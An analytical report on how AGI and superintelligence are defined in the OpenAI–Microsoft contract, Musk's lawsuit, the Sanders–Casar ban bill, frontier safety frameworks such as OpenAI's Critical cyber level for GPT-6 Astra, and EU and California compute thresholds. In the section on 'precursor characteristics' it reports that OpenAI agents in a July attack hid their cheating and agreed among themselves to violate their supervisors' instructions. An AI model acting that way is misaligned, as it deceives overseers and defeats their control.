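| Microsoft's licence for models and products | To 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive only until AGI | To 2032; no longer exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Only on Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
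| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

The October agreement had already removed much of the original restriction by letting Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models after a declaration of AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". A declaration would still have affected exclusivity, research secrets and financial terms.

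The revenue-sharing agreement gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite financial interests in whether the panel verified AGI. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a report on the later amendment. Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI could stop owing Microsoft a share of new revenue. Microsoft would have lost those payments, although its large stake in OpenAI would have offset part of the loss.

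An independent panel was a reasonable answer to this conflict of interest. Under the published terms, it would have checked any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which protected Microsoft from a premature claim, but it could not declare AGI itself if OpenAI stayed silent. The companies also didn't publish who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or whether either side could appeal.

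OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish the definition that the panel would apply. This matters because different definitions call for different experts. Financial analysts could judge whether a system was capable of generating $100 billion in profits. Labour economists would be more useful for applying the Charter's definition, and test designers would be more useful for applying a definition based on unfamiliar tasks.

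The same agreement also included a condition that engineers can measure. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing power thresholds. The companies set these well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

### From February to April 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement published the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their relationship hadn't changed (OpenAI, 2026). They also said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they still didn't disclose the definition. The $100 billion condition from 2023 may still apply, or the companies may have replaced it in October 2025.

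Two months later, on 27 April, they announced the amendment. Neither the announcement nor the terms in the version Microsoft posted mention AGI. Under the amendment, OpenAI would continue its payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and he noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously calls it an "apparent reference" to the clause.

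Willison's reading is hard to dispute for the licence and the payments, because both now have fixed end dates. It is less certain for the research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to these methods would end early if the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement doesn't mention this provision. Aguilera Briones also points out that the companies haven't disclosed whether the panel still has a function, or why they changed the terms. The companies gave general reasons such as flexibility and predictability, but did not say that the AGI condition had been unworkable.

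By the time Brockman made his remark about Astra, declaring AGI would no longer have saved OpenAI any revenue-share payments, but it could still have attracted customers and investors.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, argued in his complaint that Microsoft's licence of September 2020 didn't cover GPT-4, because the licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI and GPT-4 was an AGI. He asked the court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*.

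Musk's complaint offered thin evidence that GPT-4 was AGI. It made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but doesn't know first-hand. It said that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average human. The Decoder's *Elon Musk thinks GPT-4 is AGI, sues OpenAI* objected that other tests, such as the GAIA benchmark, showed reasoning to be one of the model's weaknesses. Musk's lawyers also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of an AGI system. The word "incomplete" counts against Musk, since an incomplete AGI is arguably not yet an AGI.

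GPT-4 also did badly by more precise standards. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave it 27 out of 100, and it plainly did not outperform humans at most paid work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had, however, made a claim similar to Musk's in 2023. A court would have had to choose between definitions before it could consider the evidence, and Freethink doubted that a judge or jury could decide such a question. By the complaint's own account, the licence left the decision to OpenAI's board, so Musk was asking the court to decide in the board's place.

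No court ruled on the claim. Musk dropped the suit one day before a San Francisco court was due to consider dismissing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. He then brought a federal case, which had been narrowed to two claims by the time of the trial, according to AI Law Wiki. The trial began on 27 April 2026, the day OpenAI and Microsoft announced their amendment. It was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves.

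On 18 May, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. It also reports that Musk complained that nobody had ruled on the substance of the case and that he planned to appeal. An antitrust question remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

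An appeal on these grounds would probably not reopen the question of whether GPT-4 is AGI. The answer would also make little difference to Microsoft's current rights, because since October 2025 its licence has covered models built after AGI is reached as well as before.

### Who writes, gains, certifies and revises

Aguilera Briones proposes a method for judging whether a definition of AGI is good enough to settle public disputes. It begins by grading the definition low, partial or high on five questions:

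- Can people turn it into a test on whose result competent judges would agree?
- Does it require ability across genuinely different fields, or success at tasks the system wasn't prepared for?
- Does it specify whether the system must set its own goals?
- Does it specify the human or other standard for comparison?
- Will the same rule have a comparable meaning in later years?

The grades have no total, because a total would hide the differences between definitions. The Charter's definition receives "partial" on all five questions. For example, it specifies a comparison with human workers, but not which occupations count or how much supervision, time and money the system may use. Chollet's definition does better, with "high" on the questions about testing, breadth and the standard for comparison.

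The second half of the method is an audit of the people and institutions behind a definition. It records who wrote the definition, who has a material interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones applies the audit to both the Charter and the Microsoft contract. Combined with the companies' published terms and Musk's complaint, it gives roughly this picture:

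| Question | Charter | Contract before October 2025 | Contract from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | OpenAI | OpenAI and Microsoft, in unpublished terms | OpenAI and Microsoft, in unpublished terms |
| Who gains? | OpenAI, if it decides that no rival is close enough to assist | OpenAI from a declaration, Microsoft from a delay | The same, but Microsoft has less to lose |
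| Who certifies? | Nobody is named | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, experts verify |
| Who may revise it? | OpenAI | The two companies together | The two companies together |

Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI and Microsoft redesigned these arrangements twice within seven years. They could do so because each had something to offer the other. People outside the contract had no such bargaining power, even though OpenAI had justified its approach to AGI by saying it would benefit humanity. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point about governments that adopt a definition written by a foreign company, since they can't renegotiate it if it stops suiting them.

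The method's main limit is that the same person wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and adds that the framework's author would benefit professionally from its wider use. The paper's appendix gives rules for repeating the scoring, but independent scorers haven't yet tested whether they would reach the same grades.

The grade for autonomy shows why a second scorer would help. Aguilera Briones gives the Charter "partial" on this question because replacing a worker implies a view on autonomy that the definition leaves unstated. That reason is wrong, because the Charter's definition begins with the words "highly autonomous systems". One could still defend the grade, since OpenAI doesn't specify how autonomous a system must be or whether it must set its own goals. The audit is less vulnerable to this kind of error because it mostly records facts that readers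 can check against published documents.

Aguilera Briones doesn't score conditions in contracts, but the reported $100 billion condition would score very unevenly. It sets a clearer standard than the Charter because it names an exact sum. But it doesn't require breadth or autonomy, and it compares the system with a financial target instead of a person. It was probably easier for the two companies to apply than the Charter's definition, but only because it measured something other than general intelligence.

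### Is a loose term good enough for a mission?

OpenAI could defend the Charter's loose wording by arguing that a founding document serves a different purpose from a contract. Aguilera Briones accepts part of this argument. People who only need a shared vocabulary to work towards a common goal can tolerate vagueness that a judge or an auditor can't. For example, an employee who wants AI to benefit everyone doesn't need to know exactly when a system becomes an AGI.

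Precise wording also goes out of date. One of the detailed conditions Metaculus wrote in 2020 depends on a contest that has since closed. If OpenAI had listed tests in the Charter in 2018, most would probably have been obsolete by 2026, whereas a general description of outperforming people at paid work is still understandable.

Altman has lost interest in defining AGI precisely. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* quotes him calling AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and planned to define that goal when the time came. The Decoder found it ironic that the companies were still basing deals worth billions on AGI. The criticism is fair, because payments under a contract can still depend on a term that is too vague to be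 useful in research.

The defence works for the Charter's mission statement but not for its promise to assist a rival. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to give up a race it had spent years and billions of dollars trying to win. The looser the condition, the easier it would be for OpenAI to conclude, even sincerely, that it hadn't been met.

OpenAI could have reduced this problem while keeping the broad definition, for example by asking an outside body to judge once a year whether any safety-minded project had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The body wouldn't need a fixed list of tests and could revise its methods as the technology changed. Its forecasts might still be wrong, but OpenAI wouldn't be the only judge of its own obligation. OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar in their October 2025 contract when they added an expert panel to a definition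 that the public couldn't see.

In April 2026, the companies simplified most of the contract by replacing AGI with the years 2030 and 2032. Fixed dates work for payments and licences, where both sides mainly want to know how long an arrangement will last. They would make no sense for the Charter's promise to help a rival, because the reason for helping depends on how close that rival is to AGI.

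## The human comparison in bills and statutes

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, under which someone could go to prison for building an AI system that performs too well compared with humans. People bound by a criminal law can't change its terms themselves, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft could remove most of the AGI terms from their contract when those terms no longer suited them.

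### Two descriptions of one threshold

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. They published the text on 23 September, which their press release gives as the day they introduced it. The bill still had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Sanders had introduced it on 3 September. But the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text wasn't out yet.

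The sponsors described the threshold differently on the two dates. The first version is in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The second is in the press release of 23 September, which appears in full in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | Summary, 3 September | Press release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
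| Comparison with human cognitive performance | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that "can easily be modified" to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Learning or unfamiliar tasks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

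Both are summaries, and a court would apply the text of the bill. The second is probably the better guide to that text, because the sponsors issued it with the bill. The Associated Press, which received the bill first, also wrote "exceeds" in its report, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But press releases often shorten definitions, so the missing phrase about modification doesn't show that the sponsors dropped it.

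As Roll Call explains, people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that goes beyond AGI, which would itself equal human reasoning. Under the September 3 wording, however, a system that only matched people across a broad range of tasks would be a superintelligence. This standard is easier to meet than several definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in all ten areas of their test battery, and OpenAI's Charter requires a system to outperform people at most paid work. A company could therefore break a ban on superintelligence with a product that few researchers would call an AGI.

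Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and developers would have to pause work on advanced AI until the department had written safety rules.

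### Applying the threshold to a model

Suppose an examiner divides office work into 20 areas and tests an AI model against people in each. The numbers here are invented.

| Human baseline | Model better | Level | Model worse | Meets the 3 September wording? | Meets the 23 September wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 13 | 3 | 4 | Yes, 16 of 20 | Yes, 13 of 20 |
| Typical professional in that area | 6 | 3 | 11 | Arguable, 9 of 20 | No, 6 of 20 |
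| Best specialist in that area | 1 | 1 | 18 | No, 2 of 20 | No, 1 of 20 |

The verdict depends more on which humans the model is compared with than on which of the two wordings is used. Both wordings clearly give the same verdict when the model is compared with typical adults or with the best specialists. They may give different verdicts when it is compared with professionals, because someone then has to decide whether nine areas out of 20 are "a broad range".

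The result also depends on how the areas are divided. Suppose mathematics and programming are among the six areas, out of 20, where the model beats professionals. Another examiner splits each of them into ten specialities, and the model beats professionals in all of those too. The model is now better in 24 of 38 areas, and so exceeds professionals in "most domains", although neither the model nor the professionals have changed.

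The best models of late 2026 are in much the same position as this invented one, because "human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of ordinary adults or of professionals. A prosecutor could compare the models with ordinary adults and cite Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it appears to have beaten the typical participant. She could also cite Ethan Mollick's opinion that Fable 5.2 was "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. A defence lawyer would compare the same models with professionals and cite Epoch AI, which found that none of six leading models met the standard it expects of an employee.

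A court might also take "exceeds human cognitive performance" to mean exceeding the best human in most domains, because US judges traditionally read a criminal law in the defendant's favour when it remains truly ambiguous. The ban would then cover no existing model, so the loose wording is a risk for its sponsors as well as for developers.

Neither summary mentions learning, so a system could meet the threshold while being very bad at unfamiliar tasks, as it could under OpenAI's Charter. The phrase "can easily be modified" partly accounts for learning, because a system that learns new skills efficiently is easy to modify in this sense. Under the September 3 wording, such a system might be illegal before it had learned to do much.

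The phrase is meant to stop developers from selling a powerful model with its memory switched off and letting customers switch it on. But how easily a model can be improved depends on who is trying and what tools they have. Changing two settings in the harness almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. A company could test its model honestly, find that it fell short of the threshold, and be in breach a month later because someone else had published better software for running it.

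### Why a criminal law needs fair notice

People can obey a law only if they can tell beforehand what it forbids. US courts treat this as part of the constitutional right to due process and will not enforce a criminal law so vague that an ordinary person must guess its meaning. Vague laws also let officials decide afterwards whom to punish. If a law doesn't specify which humans a model is compared with, a prosecutor could compare one company's model with average adults and leave a rival alone because its model can't beat specialists.

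An Oklahoma wage law had a similar defect. It made it a crime for state contractors to pay workers less than "the current rate" of wages in "the locality". In *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the US Supreme Court held that the law was too vague to enforce. Employers paid different wages for the same kind of work, so there was no single current rate, and the locality had no clear boundary. "Human cognitive performance" across "most domains" raises the same two problems, because people differ in ability and there is no agreed list of domains.

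A statute can be somewhat vague and still be valid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate its risk. But the Court did not doubt that a law may apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. The phrase "most domains" might survive on this reasoning if Congress fixed the human baseline and prosecutors had to rely on a system's actual test results. "Can easily be modified" looks more vulnerable, since a jury would have to imagine a version of the system that may not exist.

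Developers also can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and users may discover further abilities months later. If training counts as "developing" a superintelligence, a developer could commit the crime before anyone could know she was doing so.

The proposed department could help with this. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit their plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. US courts have viewed a law more favourably when people can ask a regulator to clarify it. However, approval solves the problem only if it protects the company from prosecution when someone later compares its model with a different group of humans.

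An intent requirement would also help. The penalties in the sponsors' summary apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and US law normally treats an attempt as a crime only if the person meant to bring about the forbidden result. Some companies would find it hard to deny such intent. OpenAI's stated goal is to build AGI, which its Charter defines in terms close to a system that exceeds humans in most domains. After such a law passed, a prosecutor could also quote an executive's remarks about having reached AGI.

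The ban would thus give every developer a reason to deny having built AGI, whereas OpenAI stood to gain by declaring it under its old contract with Microsoft. Developers would also have a reason to avoid carefully comparing their systems with humans, since a good result could be evidence against them. To prevent this, Congress would need to make testing compulsory or have the department do it.

Congress could write a clearer offence. The department could publish its tests, name the people who set the human baseline, and rule on each system. Prosecutors could then charge only those who continued to develop or run a system after the department had ruled against it. Researchers would still dispute the tests, but developers would know when to stop. However, the criminal penalty would apply only after someone had built the system, and the sponsors want to prevent anyone from building it.

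### Disempowerment and "precursor characteristics"

A system would also count as a superintelligence if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This second test doesn't compare the system with people, so it could cover a program that was extremely good at breaking into computers and manipulating officials but couldn't keep accounts or translate a letter. The human comparison might not cover such a program because its abilities are too narrow.

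The ban covers any system that meets either test, so the second test only widens it. A system that surpassed people in accounting, translation and most other office work would be illegal under the first test even if it posed no danger. If the ban covered only systems that met both tests, harmless systems would be legal, but so would a narrow program that could bring down a government.

The second test is closer to what Sanders and Casar fear, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can run the experiment, and whether a system has "sufficient capabilities" also depends on its access to money and computers and on how well governments defend themselves, so a system could meet the test one year and fail it the next without changing. The September 3 summary widened the test further by adding "undermining" the US government, which might describe a very effective propaganda tool. In practice, the department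 would have to test for component abilities, such as hacking, and judge how dangerous they are in combination.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a provision Casar highlighted on 23 September. Roll Call lists three examples: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. These are more specific than "human cognitive performance" but not necessarily more demanding, since a language model that bluffs against people in poker deceives them.

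Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' public statements give this considerable support. They say in their press release that existing AI can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. In their first announcement, they also cited the July attack on the company Hugging Face. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents involved tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, so it would be hard to argue that these agents couldn't deceive humans.

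The sponsors apparently want the bill to affect current systems, which the magazine treats as an objection. In the press release, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or replacing humans in the development of AI. He also told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Those aims may conflict, because a model that can help develop a vaccine may also be able to help someone make a virus more dangerous. How many existing models the bill would ban depends on how much help counts as "uplift" and how much deception counts as a capacity to deceive.

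### The case for a wide definition

Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies can't be trusted to decide when to stop. Sanders said that if the companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar objected to relying on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

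Some people who build these systems agree. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take that gamble. Another supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe and supported a ban for the foreseeable future.

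If the stakes are as high as claimed, a definition that is too narrow is much worse than one that is too wide. A wide definition might delay useful products or keep them off the market, but a narrow one might allow a system that nobody can control. A law that took effect only once a system clearly exceeded humans could come too late. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from half a per cent to almost 100 in about six months, so regulators can't count on a long warning.

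This is a good argument for a low threshold, but not for an unclear one. A town worried about accidents can lower its speed limit from 50 kilometres an hour to 30, and drivers will know what to do. It gains nothing by replacing the number with an order to drive well below a dangerous speed. Sanders and Casar could create a similar margin of safety by setting the threshold at a modest score on named tests, even if many systems above it were harmless.

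Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach". The Associated Press gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in the November midterm elections. The bill was still a proposal when Reason criticized it on 19 November.

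Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, TIME). If two countries adopted such bans with different human baselines, one could outlaw a system that the other allowed. Developers could then move their work to the more permissive country, which is one reason the US sponsors also want an international agreement.

### Bills that ask for information

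A loose definition does less harm when only a report depends on it. In July 2025, a Senate bill proposed a steering committee to study what AGI would mean for national defence. The text published by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor defines AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", in contrast to narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

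This definition leaves open the same questions as the Sanders–Casar ban. It doesn't mention learning or unfamiliar tasks, and the word "potential" could cover a system that is still well below human level. This breadth is an advantage for a committee whose job is to look ahead, because studying a system that later disappoints carries no criminal penalty. According to BillTrack50, the committee would have until 31 January 2027 to submit a public report, and its work would end in December 2027.

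The bill went to the Armed Services Committee on 31 July 2025. Congress later included a committee similar to the one the bill proposed in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to use this committee to study the future of advanced AI, including AGI. It shows that legislators can mention AGI in a statute without making punishment depend on the term.

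Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems and estimate how likely they are to cause harmful incidents. The human comparison appears in the bill's opening statement of Congress's views, which Congress Docket summarizes as a need for testing "as AI approaches human-level capabilities across domains". Such statements explain why Congress is acting but don't impose duties by themselves, so testing could begin without proof that a particular system had reached human level.

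Developers covered by the bill would have to take part and disclose material such as code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). This could help with a problem outside researchers had with ARC, which was that they couldn't check what the models had been trained on. Officials with access to the training data could search it for the test tasks and similar ones, and could test the system on tasks they had good reason to think were unfamiliar. The data would be hard to search thoroughly because there is so much of it, but officials would still have much better evidence than the public does.

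LegisTrack lists the bill as in committee. The idea also appears in a broader proposal from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, which includes an Energy Department programme of the same name. That programme would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control over an AI system.

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar published their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super". He thought "artificial" made intelligence "sound fake". Common Dreams reported that he had directed his administration to make the change, and concluded from his remarks that he didn't know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning.

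A president can choose the words that federal agencies use in their own documents, but only Congress can change a statute. Federal law already defines "artificial intelligence", and that definition remains in force whatever agencies call the technology. The same would be true of the definition in the Sanders–Casar bill if the bill passed. If the postal service bought letter-sorting software labeled "super intelligence", the label would not make the software illegal, because the software can't do most of what people do and can't overthrow the government.

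The new name matters more where a legal text doesn't define the term. Courts then usually give the term its ordinary meaning, and official usage can influence their view of that meaning. A contract for "super intelligence" services might cover any AI software, or only systems far beyond human ability. Policy statements have the same ambiguity. Trump told the UN that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", which could mean support for the AI industry in general or for the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

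Under the sponsors' bill, the new department would work with the State Department to negotiate a worldwide ban on superintelligence. If the State Department used "super intelligence" in its own papers for everything from spam filters to Astra, negotiators would have to define the term in the treaty before other countries could tell what the United States was asking them to give up.

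## Thresholds set by dangerous capability and by training compute

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's own safety rules. Only a small group of testers would have access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked Astra to the arrival of AGI. His remark changed nobody's duties, because the Microsoft payments no longer depended on AGI and the proposed ban on superintelligence was not law. The Critical classification did affect how OpenAI could develop Astra and what it could sell.

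### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if, without human help, it finds and exploits zero-day flaws (flaws that a program's maintainers don't yet know about) at every level of severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Hardened systems have strong extra protections. A model meets the second if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

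Neither condition compares the model with people or requires it to be good at anything else.

Some of OpenAI's evidence came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had learned about the flaws from its training data. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day (previously unknown) flaws that it discovered during the test. The drop from 100 to 39 doesn't measure contamination exactly, because ExploitBench gives partial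 credit and OpenAI describes the second score as the rate of fully successful attacks.

OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Using up to 64 subagents (helper agents) in parallel, Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. Astra took up to 12 hours to find a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

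An outside company, Irregular, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This appears to conflict with a classification based on hardened targets, though Irregular may have defined "hardened" more strictly, or its tests may have given Astra less time. It is also debatable whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems.

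The classification still seems reasonable, since waiting for a model to break into many critical systems would defeat the purpose of the threshold. But it was a judgement, and the wording of the levels leaves a lot open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 rules, called the lower "High" threshold for cyber vague and the Critical one "extremely high". In a later post, OpenAI described High as including working zero-day attacks on "well-defended systems", which is hard to distinguish from the first condition for Critical.

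### What the classification changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High capability level, and also during development for one that reaches the Critical level. For cybersecurity, it says OpenAI will "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter security and a pause in any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring of this kind needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checks.

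The halt was partial, because Astra work that met the new requirements continued. A stricter reader of the framework could argue that all development should have stopped until the safeguards were in place. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but it attributes that pause to the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved other models. This makes the threshold's effect hard to separate from the attack's.

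According to OpenAI, the public version of Astra reviews code for flaws and writes patches but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack. The restrictions also affect some people whose work has nothing to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may mistake ordinary work for misuse. A ChatGPT user may then be asked to review the flagged action, but when a company uses Astra through its own software, the task stops.

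### How companies set their levels

OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes how someone or something could use AI to cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then describes the ability that would make such harm possible and chooses tests for it. A high enough score is a warning sign, and experts may then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

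Some of these tests also compare models with people, but much more narrowly. One compares them with twelve scientists with relevant doctorates on a single kind of task, answering 156 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI set the pass mark at the 80th percentile of the scientists' scores, 36.4 per cent. Astra scored 48.4 per cent.

Other pass marks have no such reference point. OpenAI held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts before choosing 0.60 as the pass mark for a test of predicting how small changes to a protein affect what it does. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI acknowledges that this mark was difficult to set.

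Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works in a similar way. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025, under the version then in force, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections for that threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached it. OpenAI used the same reasoning for Astra in August 2026. Under such a rule, a developer takes more precautions when it is uncertain, whereas OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft changed nothing until someone declared AGI.

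Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and uses tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a level for harmful manipulation. This level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

OpenAI had done the opposite that April, removing persuasion from its list. It argued that the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm and said it would deal with them through its usage rules. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old Critical level, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests.

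### Generality in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold for generality that doesn't require a system to match humans. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is about as vague as "AGI", so the European Commission published guidelines in 2025 with a rough numerical test. A model normally counts if its developer used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The number is only a guide. For example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

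The Act places heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the comparison is with other AI systems. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations meets this condition. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk.

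California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in 2025, uses a higher figure and adds a test based on revenue.

| Rule | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Significant generality; as a guide, more than $10^{23}$ operations | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
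| California, frontier developer | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Publish information about new models, report critical safety incidents |
| California, large frontier developer | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it |

The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork and is easy to check from accounts. But revenue has little to do with danger, since a start-up with no income could train the same model as a large company.

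### Counting operations

A developer can work out the number of training operations before it starts. Suppose it plans to run 20,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second but spends only 40 per cent of that capacity on useful work. The total is

$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (30 \times 86{,}400) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{25}$$

The run would cross the EU's systemic-risk line after about fourteen and a half days, but the developer knows this in advance from the training plan. The Act therefore requires the developer to give notice within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross the line, even if training hasn't finished. Tests of hacking or general intelligence can't produce a result that early, because there is no finished model to test. Regulators can also compare the developer's compute figure with its chip purchases and electricity use.

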